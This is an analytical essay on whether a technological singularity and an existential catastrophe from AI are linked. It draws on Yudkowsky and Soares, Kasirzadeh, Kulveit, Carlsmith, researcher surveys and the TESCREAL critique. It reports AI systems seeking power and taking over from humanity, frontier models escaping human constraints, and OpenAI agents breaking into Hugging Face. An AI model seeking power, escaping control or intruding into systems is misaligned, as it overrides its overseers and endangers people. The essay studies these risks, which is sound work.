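Yudkowsky now relies much less on the intelligence explosion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky founded, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. The claim is conditional, so it would hold even if companies reached superintelligence by small steps over many years. Their argument still requires a superintelligence, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win any conflict with people.

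Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from how developers make AI, rather than from the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they don't know what goals result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favored passing on genes and produced people who enjoy sweet food and use contraception. They expect training to give a superintelligence similarly unintended preferences, few of which would be best satisfied by keeping people alive.

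In their view, gradual progress doesn't remove the problem of having only one try. Developers must test any safety method on systems that cannot yet overpower humanity, and the method must then work the first time on one that can. Engineers face a similar problem with a space probe, which they can test for years on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch.

This version avoids most of the doubts about runaway growth, but it relies much more on the claim about training. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that everyone will die requires present methods to fail almost every time, and so badly that the AI does not care even slightly about people. The comparison with evolution supports this only weakly, because developers inspect their results and change course, a step natural selection lacked. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that developers mostly inspect behaviour, which can look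 right for the wrong reasons, as it did with o3. That is a good reason to think training could fail, but it doesn't show that failure is nearly certain.

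## When one happens without the other

The argument from a singularity to an existential catastrophe has several uncertain premises, so either event could happen without the other. Both could also happen, or neither. The definition of "singularity" partly determines which of these four combinations a scenario fits. Here it means an intelligence explosion that takes AI far beyond human ability, because the argument relies on that sense.

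### Both or neither

The singularity and existential catastrophe happen together in the scenario that Bostrom and Yudkowsky popularized, in which an intelligence explosion produces a superintelligence with unintended goals before people can correct it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, expects something like this. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says the institute's research scientists think that developing smarter-than-human AI this decade would result in "an unprecedented catastrophe".

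Neither a singularity nor an existential catastrophe happens if AI speeds up research for a few years, then progress slows as the remaining problems become too hard, and people adapt. That future could still include serious disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median AI expert on the panel in May and June 2026 gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause a major accident or attack by the end of 2050. The median was 70 per cent among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 35 per cent among the public. "Major" meant at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and humanity has recovered from many disasters of that size.

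### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe one overwhelming event caused by a superintelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that a more resilient society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

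Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, and criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, riots follow, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

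An accumulative catastrophe can happen without a superintelligent AI system. It starts in many places, with each AI system disturbing only the parts of society it touches, such as finance or the news. These disturbances then spread and make one another worse. A decisive catastrophe instead starts with one system that can reach almost everything civilisation depends on, and each resource it gains helps it gain more.

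Many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy recovered from COVID-19, and survivors of the wars in Kasirzadeh's scenario would still have books, farmland and reasons to rebuild. For the collapse to be an existential catastrophe, the scenario needs a further step that rules out recovery. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, which the scenario supports much better.

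Ord's view of catastrophe can include a slow decline. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be one decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum", but a slow decline can have a point of no return, and Ord dates the catastrophe to that point. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, that point could come years before the blackouts.

Critics might also say that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and proposes monitoring for early warning signs and testing the hypothesis with simulations. Until someone has run convincing simulations, the hypothesis is plausible, but its probability is very hard to estimate.

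Kasirzadeh also recommends different policies for the two hypotheses. For decisive risk, she recommends central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. Controls on the most advanced models would do little about propaganda or hijacked home appliances.

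### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, but people could also lose control of the future while the economy is booming. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When AI can do the work better and more cheaply, people lose much of the leverage this dependence gave them.

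This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that replaces them, and a government that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area then make losses in others harder to resist. For example, as more wealth comes from AI and less from human labour, its owners can spend more on influencing laws, and the laws may then do less to protect everyone else. People might end up unable to change course, or even to get what they need to live.

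Kulveit and colleagues worry that this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, because competition could still push society toward an outcome nobody wants. Many people would expect voters to stop this, or their own AI systems to protect their interests. The main question is whether people would notice the problem and cooperate while they still have leverage. States that rely on oil revenue give some reason for concern, since they depend less on taxing their citizens and many give them little say. But some oil-rich states are healthy democracies, so dependence on labour can't be the only thing that keeps governments responsive.

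Gradual disempowerment could happen without an intelligence explosion, but it requires AI that can replace people in most important work. If those systems were smarter than people, Vinge might call their arrival a singularity even if it took fifty years.

### Carlsmith's argument about power

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is closer to the classic argument, because its AI systems seek power for themselves. Carlsmith considers agents that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and in 2021 estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

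| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build such agents at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Agents that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some agents in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
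| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 5 per cent. The result is sensitive to small changes, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five estimates raises it to 12 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

None of the six steps mentions an intelligence explosion. An explosion would make the fifth step more likely, because people would have less time to respond, but many agents could also gain power together over several years. They would not need to be superintelligent if they were numerous and people had already given them access to money, weapons and infrastructure. Carlsmith therefore offers an answer to Thorstad's complaint that it is hard to see how weaker systems could cause such a large catastrophe. The answer assumes that the systems cooperate, or at least that people fail to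 play them off against one another.

### AI-assisted pandemics

An AI system can help someone make a biological weapon without having any goals. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. As an early warning, she cites work at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, where researchers examined whether AI for drug discovery could help design toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. This research shows that the same AI can be used for medicine and weapons, but it doesn't show that AI could be used to start a pandemic, because nerve agents don't spread from person to person.

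This route to catastrophe depends less on a singularity than the others do. But it may also be the least likely to cause a permanent loss, because a pandemic could kill billions of people and still leave enough survivors to rebuild.

### A singularity that goes well

Suppose an intelligence explosion happens and ends safely. AI systems cure most diseases within a decade, explain their work as well as they can, and accept correction from people, who keep deciding what kind of society they want. Progress is too fast for anyone to follow in detail, but humanity has better prospects than before.

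Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call such a transition an existential eucatastrophe if it greatly increased the expected value of the future. Their examples include the origin of life, getting past any "great filter" (a step that life is very unlikely to survive or complete), and perhaps the rise of intelligence.

By this definition, a good outcome is not always a eucatastrophe. Suppose a safe explosion leads to a future worth 100 and an unsafe one to a future worth 0. If the chance of safety is 20 per cent when the explosion begins, success raises the expected value from 20 to 100, which is clearly a eucatastrophe. If the chance is 90 per cent, success raises it only from 90 to 100. A pessimist could therefore call the transition a eucatastrophe while an optimist considered it roughly what everyone should have expected. Since Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, the pessimist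 and the optimist cannot both be right.

### If advanced AI never comes

Avoiding a singularity could be an existential catastrophe on some definitions. Suppose nobody ever builds advanced AI, and civilisation stays near its present level for a million years. People live decent lives, but they never cure ageing, settle other planets or do much else that advanced AI would have made possible.

Bostrom's definition may count this as a catastrophe, because it compares the future with the best that humanity could have achieved. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that, on his definition, "failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe". They find it more natural to reserve the word "catastrophe" for events. If life never begins on a planet where it could have, most people would call that a missed opportunity rather than a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

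Their definition requires an event that causes the loss. An irrevocable worldwide ban on advanced AI could be such an event if most of the future's potential value depended on that technology. If people instead lost interest in it over several centuries, it would be hard to say when the catastrophe happened.

The case depends heavily on people never building advanced AI. If they put it off for fifty years and then build it more safely, they lose little of a future that could last for millions of years, and may greatly improve their chances of having one. Bostrom's definition therefore gives people a reason to worry about permanent bans but very little reason to oppose a pause.

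### If machines replace humanity

Suppose instead that people build machines with rich and worthwhile lives, the human population slowly declines, and the last humans die peacefully. The machines go on making art and discoveries and treating one another well.

This scenario is an existential catastrophe if the term means the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, but it may not be if the term means the loss of long-term potential. Ord counts new moral agents as part of humanity. Convergence Analysis quotes his explanation that he focuses on humans because they are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons. On that view, the answer depends on whether the machines can recognise what is good and act on it, not on whether they have human bodies.

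However, a definition based on extinction need not be biological. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's simplest version describes the end of "our descendants". People who regard the machines as descendants, as Kurzweil probably would, can accept this definition and still deny that an extinction has occurred.

The example also assumes that the machines have worthwhile lives, which nobody knows how to check. Machines could talk about joy and feel nothing. If the value of the future depends on feeling, a world of such machines would have lost nearly all of that value, and the mistake could be permanent. Potential is also not the only thing that matters. If the machines had killed people to take their place, this would be a terrible crime even if their own lives were wonderful.

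### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the chances of the two events are related. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a singularity this century. If it happens, the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 20 per cent, and if it doesn't, the chance is 5 per cent. Out of 100 equally likely futures, there are then:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
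| Singularity | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| No singularity | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

In this example, the overall chance of catastrophe is 11 per cent. If someone proved that a singularity was impossible, the chance would fall by a little over half, to 5 per cent. The remaining risk comes from routes such as those that Kasirzadeh, Kulveit and Carlsmith describe.

The table also shows that a singularity happens in 8 of the 11 futures with a catastrophe, but a catastrophe happens in only 8 of the 40 futures with a singularity. So most singularities in the table don't end in catastrophe, even though most catastrophes follow a singularity.

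These numbers can change separately. If measurements of AI research raised the chance of a singularity from 40 to 60 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would rise only from 11 to 14 per cent. If a better training method halved the chance that a singularity would lead to catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would fall from 11 to 7 per cent, but a singularity would be as likely as before.

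### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about both an intelligence explosion and extinction. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading venues. In one version of the extinction question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so a minority gave much higher figures.

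These answers suggest that many researchers distinguish the two ideas, since they consider an explosion far more likely than extinction. But the medians can't be combined into a single forecast, because they come from different rounds and because the argument for an explosion can be broadly correct even if something prevents one. The extinction question also covers the peaceful replacement of humanity by machines, which not everyone would regard as a catastrophe.

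Critics doubt that the extinction figures mean much. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction already promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and found little sign of existential concern in their answers. This doesn't contradict the 5 per cent figure. The open question measures what comes to mind first, and someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance when asked for a number can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

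People who fear AI may also be more likely to answer the survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15 per cent of the researchers it contacted took part in 2023, and the invitation did not mention risk. Researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that strongly worried respondents did not produce the result, though it also means that much of the result rests on quick guesses. Selection can matter far more in other groups. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent when asked a similar question beforehand.

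AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024 and in 2025 described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This shows serious concern, but a person could want a slower pace because of job losses or cyberattacks without expecting extinction.

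### How closely the two risks move together

Many people who work on advanced AI would object that the four combinations are misleading in practice. In their view, most of the existential risk from AI comes from a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or a few years. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that automated research might accelerate AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace.

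In the extreme case, someone with MIRI's views might put the chance of catastrophe after a singularity at 95 per cent. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the overall chance of catastrophe is then 41 per cent, almost the same as the 40 per cent chance of a singularity. For this person, any evidence that a singularity is coming is also evidence of a catastrophe, and preventing a singularity is the best way to prevent a catastrophe.

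The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 2 per cent. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median rises to 10 per cent. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress adds to the danger because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a large one occurred.

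These figures partly support the objection. Experts evidently think speed matters a great deal, but they also think considerable danger remains without rapid progress. The figures are only indirect evidence, because rapid progress is not quite the same as an intelligence explosion, and losing a tenth of humanity is not an existential catastrophe.

Whether most of the risk comes from rapid progress depends on how likely rapid progress is. If one person held both median estimates, a 40 per cent chance of rapid progress would make the total risk 5.2 per cent, with 4 points coming from rapid progress. A 10 per cent chance would make the total 2.8 per cent, with 1 point coming from rapid progress. Rapid progress accounts for half the risk when its chance is one in six. So people who expect a singularity have good reason to concentrate on it, but a person who thinks it very unlikely should expect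 most of the danger from AI to arise without one.

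## Do the two ideas belong to one ideology?

People who expect a singularity often fear a catastrophe too, partly because very fast progress would leave little time to correct mistakes. Some critics offer another explanation. They say both ideas, though worded differently, come from one small movement whose members imagine superhuman AI as either a saviour or a destroyer.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

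The Extropians were libertarian futurists who hoped that technology would let intelligence and lifespans grow without limit. In 1991 one Extropian writer, Mark Potts, defined a "singularitarian" as someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean an activist who tries to bring the singularity about, and in 2000 Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles for such activists. They were to regard the singularity as possible, secular rather than mystical, good for the world, and something to work towards. Kurzweil later used the word more loosely, for anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

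Yudkowsky also founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within eight months he had started to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making AI friendly to people.

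The institute kept its name for another twelve years. In December 2012, Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found, acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its announcement, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute was also moving from what it called "movement-building" to technical research. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong member wrote that the word "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" anyway.

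The renaming changed the institute's vocabulary but not its view of the danger. MIRI said that its mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, and Yudkowsky had begun to worry more than ten years before the name changed.

The term "existential risk" comes from the same circle. Bostrom, who coined it, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose members want people to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. According to Globaia, a website that summarises research on these movements, he and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s. Transhumanism influenced his 2002 classes of catastrophe, which depended partly on whether humanity reached "posthumanity", a criterion that few people outside the movement would have chosen.

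### The religious reading

The science fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of the world. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which compares Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings with the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. In both, a flawed world is about to give way to a perfect one, which people will enter in new and better bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil differ in holding that evolution, rather than God, guarantees the change.

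An apocalypse usually includes both judgement and paradise, so this reading could explain why talk of doom and talk of salvation appear together. But it fits the talk of salvation much better. A rapture takes believers to heaven, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, including the people who predicted it.

Eden argues that critics confuse two scenarios. In one, people merge with technology and escape disease and ageing. In the other, separate machines become superintelligent and may threaten humanity. Critics describe the singularity as religious, which fits the first scenario, and then use that label to dismiss the second. Eden's division is a little too neat, since Altman expects great benefits from separate machines and Vinge worried that enhanced people might become a sinister elite. But the complaint is fair, because showing that immortality is a religious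 hope doesn't show that a superintelligent machine would be safe.

In a paper for the *Singularity Hypotheses* volume, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made the more precise charge that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, meaning that they believe on faith alone. They compared this belief with belief in miracles, since both concern momentous events that are distant in time and that the believer has not seen. Such a belief can be rational if a good argument or good observations support it, but they found neither for the singularity. They did not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

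Their conclusion depends on the evidence available when they wrote, and that evidence has changed. In 2012 nobody had measured AI speeding up AI research, as METR has now done at Anthropic. Expecting a few years of very rapid progress no longer requires faith. The charge of relying on faith is still strong against anyone who is sure that progress will continue until machines are as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice.

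### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the broadest version of the claim in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope that posthuman minds will spread through the universe), rationalism (the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning), effective altruism (the use of evidence and calculation to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the distant future has great moral weight). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

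The argument, which Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises at more length, has roughly these steps:

1. Transhumanism grew out of the eugenics movement.
2. The other six ideologies have close ties to transhumanism, and many people belong to several of them.
3. All seven combine a hope of utopia with a fear of apocalypse, and superhuman AI could bring either.
4. Their communities have kept some of the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics.
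5. Their wealthy supporters have great influence over AI research.
6. Therefore, these ideologies drive the race to build AGI.

The first step has good historical support. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Modern transhumanists reply that they want individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas eugenicists wanted to control who had children. Gebru and Torres doubt that the two movements are so distinct, and call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics.

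The ties between the groups are also well documented. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met their early investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit. MIRI, which began by promoting the singularity and later warned of extinction, thus also helped one of the leading AI companies get started.

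The third step is the most relevant to whether the two framings are distinct. Gebru and Torres call the utopia and the apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". In the view they describe, AGI with the right values will solve humanity's problems, and AGI with the wrong values will by default lead to doom. Torres adds in *TESCREAL* that followers see no way to reach utopia without AGI, so they want to build it as quickly as possible while keeping it under control. This fits people who run AI companies while warning about AI well, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wants the companies to stop.

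Gebru and Torres cite 1996 messages on the Extropians' mailing list, in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, as evidence of discriminatory attitudes. They also cite a score for rating people that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. According to Carla Cremer, the critic of existential risk research mentioned earlier, the score would have taken points away from anyone with an average IQ. These are serious charges against the communities and a reason to be careful about letting them speak for humanity, but they don't affect technical questions such as how quickly software efficiency doubles.

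The last step is the weakest. Some of the companies were founded partly for ideological reasons, but they now have billions of dollars in revenue, and governments fear falling behind one another. The race would probably continue even if every founder lost interest in the singularity. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not share these worldviews, which makes it harder to tell how much the worldviews still contribute to the race.

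Gebru and Torres also object to AGI for a reason that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against its intended use, but a system meant to do everything has no definite use to test it against. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems with narrow, well-defined purposes.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical concept of correlation. His eugenics doesn't make correlations unreliable, because anyone can check the mathematics. The arguments about AI can be checked in the same way. They are also older than the movement, since Turing warned in 1951 that machines might take control and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

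A belief's origin matters more when the main evidence for it is that certain people believe it. If a hundred researchers formed their opinions by reading the same few books, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. People who choose to work on AI risk also tend to have already thought the risk was large. So readers have good reason to discount the probabilities that members of these communities give, but much less reason to discount an experiment such as the one on OpenAI's o3, whose result didn't depend on the researchers' hopes for the future.

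In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan grants that the label identifies something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people AI could have saved will die if it is delayed. Yet both assume that there is nothing unique about human minds, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

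Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. For example, some effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. The label also covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI, and Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, so it can't be used to predict which of the two a person favors, which is what most people would want to know.

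Brennan then argues that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, and hardly at all about philosophy. This is true only if the risk is fairly large. A 5 per cent chance of extinction amounts to an expected 400 million deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, which is reason enough to act even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected number would be eight, and most people would turn to other problems. But a longtermist who accepted Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 possible digital people could still put reducing that tiny risk above everything else.

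The shared ideology therefore matters mainly when the risks are tiny. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive long before 2100, and that longtermist philosophers mostly regard arguments from minuscule probabilities as paradoxes to solve. If so, few of them rely on such arguments, which are the step outsiders find hardest to accept.

### People who hold one idea without the other

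Andreessen belongs to a wider group, the effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Many of them welcome a singularity and dismiss the existential risk. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the slogans of what he called a long campaign to demoralise people about technology. *AI 时代的数智治理* (陈, 2025), a Chinese journal article on governing AI, treats accelerationism and the effort to align superintelligence as opposing philosophies. Accelerationists share much of the movement's picture of the future, which shows that someone can accept that picture without fearing an existential catastrophe.

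Torres is an example of the reverse, a former longtermist who now rejects the whole bundle but, by Brennan's account, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres has also written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate. Torres, the bundle's best-known critic, therefore wants much the same thing from AI companies as Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent targets of that criticism.

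Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became concerned about the risk after decades of research on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but that the technology's progress had changed his mind. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*. The abstract lists this alongside large-scale social harms and malicious uses, and does not mention a singularity. One co-author, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, would be hard to place in any of the seven ideologies.

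Hinton and Bengio are not completely independent witnesses. Hinton often makes an argument very close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which is years older. Hinton and Bengio added expert judgement about how fast the technology was moving and how little anyone understood its workings.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The Chinese Communist Party is ideologically very far from Californian transhumanism. In September 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that China's minister of state security had named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. According to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), China rejected American executives' warnings that AI might destroy humanity, calling them "fearmongering".

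Two months later the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on AI governance, 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated the passage in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors did not regard it as a mistake.

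The warning takes up one sentence in a long paragraph, after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest of the essay is about the gap between rich and poor countries and about export controls. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slower development.

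The translation of *Qiushi*'s phrase 智能爆发 is also uncertain. Some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "burst" of intelligence. In *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, 余 (2026), a columnist on the Chinese site Sina, used a different word, 爆炸, which literally means an explosion, when describing automated researchers who fit ten years of progress into one. The stronger meaning, "explosion", seems more likely for *Qiushi*'s phrase because its essay also says that AI can iterate on its own and that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution.

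*Qiushi*'s writers drew on Bostrom and Hinton for these ideas. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), retold Bostrom's story of the AI that turns the Earth into paperclips and cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will escape human control completely. The columnist on Sina took the definition of existential risk directly from Bostrom's former institute at Oxford.

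The movement's history explains how this vocabulary reached Beijing and why the intelligence explosion and the threat to survival arrived together. It can't explain why a Party journal would print these ideas, since its editors have no stake in a posthuman future. They may believe the warning or find it useful. The July commentary blamed the break-in partly on America's market-led approach to AI, and the November essay presents China as a leader in global governance. Either way, the editors accept a danger Yudkowsky spent years describing but reject his remedy, because they want development to continue under human control.

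## Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics argue that warnings of extinction from AI, even if sincere and true, do damage by drawing attention away from more urgent present harms. These are the harms AI already causes through biased decisions, misinformation, job loss and unsafe chatbots.

This distraction argument can mean that people who read about extinction worry less about deepfakes, that donors and researchers neglect biased software because superintelligence is more exciting, or that legislators spend their limited time on AI systems that don't exist. These claims need different evidence, and each could be true without the others. For example, voters might care about deepfakes as much as ever while their parliament discusses only superintelligence.

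### The argument in 2023

Within weeks of the 2023 statement on extinction, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. They compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). They wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". They also feared that it would push countries into a race and let a few technology executives dominate the debate.

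At a conference that June, Timnit Gebru, co-author of the TESCREAL paper, argued that talk of existential threat was a diversion by the same people who were putting large sums into AI companies. She asked why anyone should trust people who praise AI and then switch to warning about it.

Swoboda and colleagues turn such complaints into an explicit argument. They begin with four alleged effects of talk about existential risk:

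1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. Technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from today's real harms. Swoboda and colleagues think the argument is largely unsupported.

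Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors, and the rush to build similar systems then made people worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms.

They agree that executives are prominent in the debate, but executives dominated policy debates in other industries too. Tobacco and energy companies usually did so by playing down the dangers. Academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the 2023 statement, and many of them had no product to sell.

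Swoboda and colleagues dispute the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google, whose chief executive called biased pictures from its image generator "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. They also cite OpenAI employees who complained that the company's restrictive agreements stopped them from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise the danger of its products would have little reason to restrict such warnings.

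In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

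These objections are strong against the claim that talk of extinction created the four effects, but weaker against the claim that powerful executives would have dominated the debate anyway and have found extinction a convenient subject. The third objection has also become weaker, since the heads of several AI companies now publicly warn about future risks. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. This affiliation is relevant, though readers can check the arguments for themselves.

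### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. His post had over 37 million views. Within days Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were calling for a slowdown, and people were again arguing that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms.

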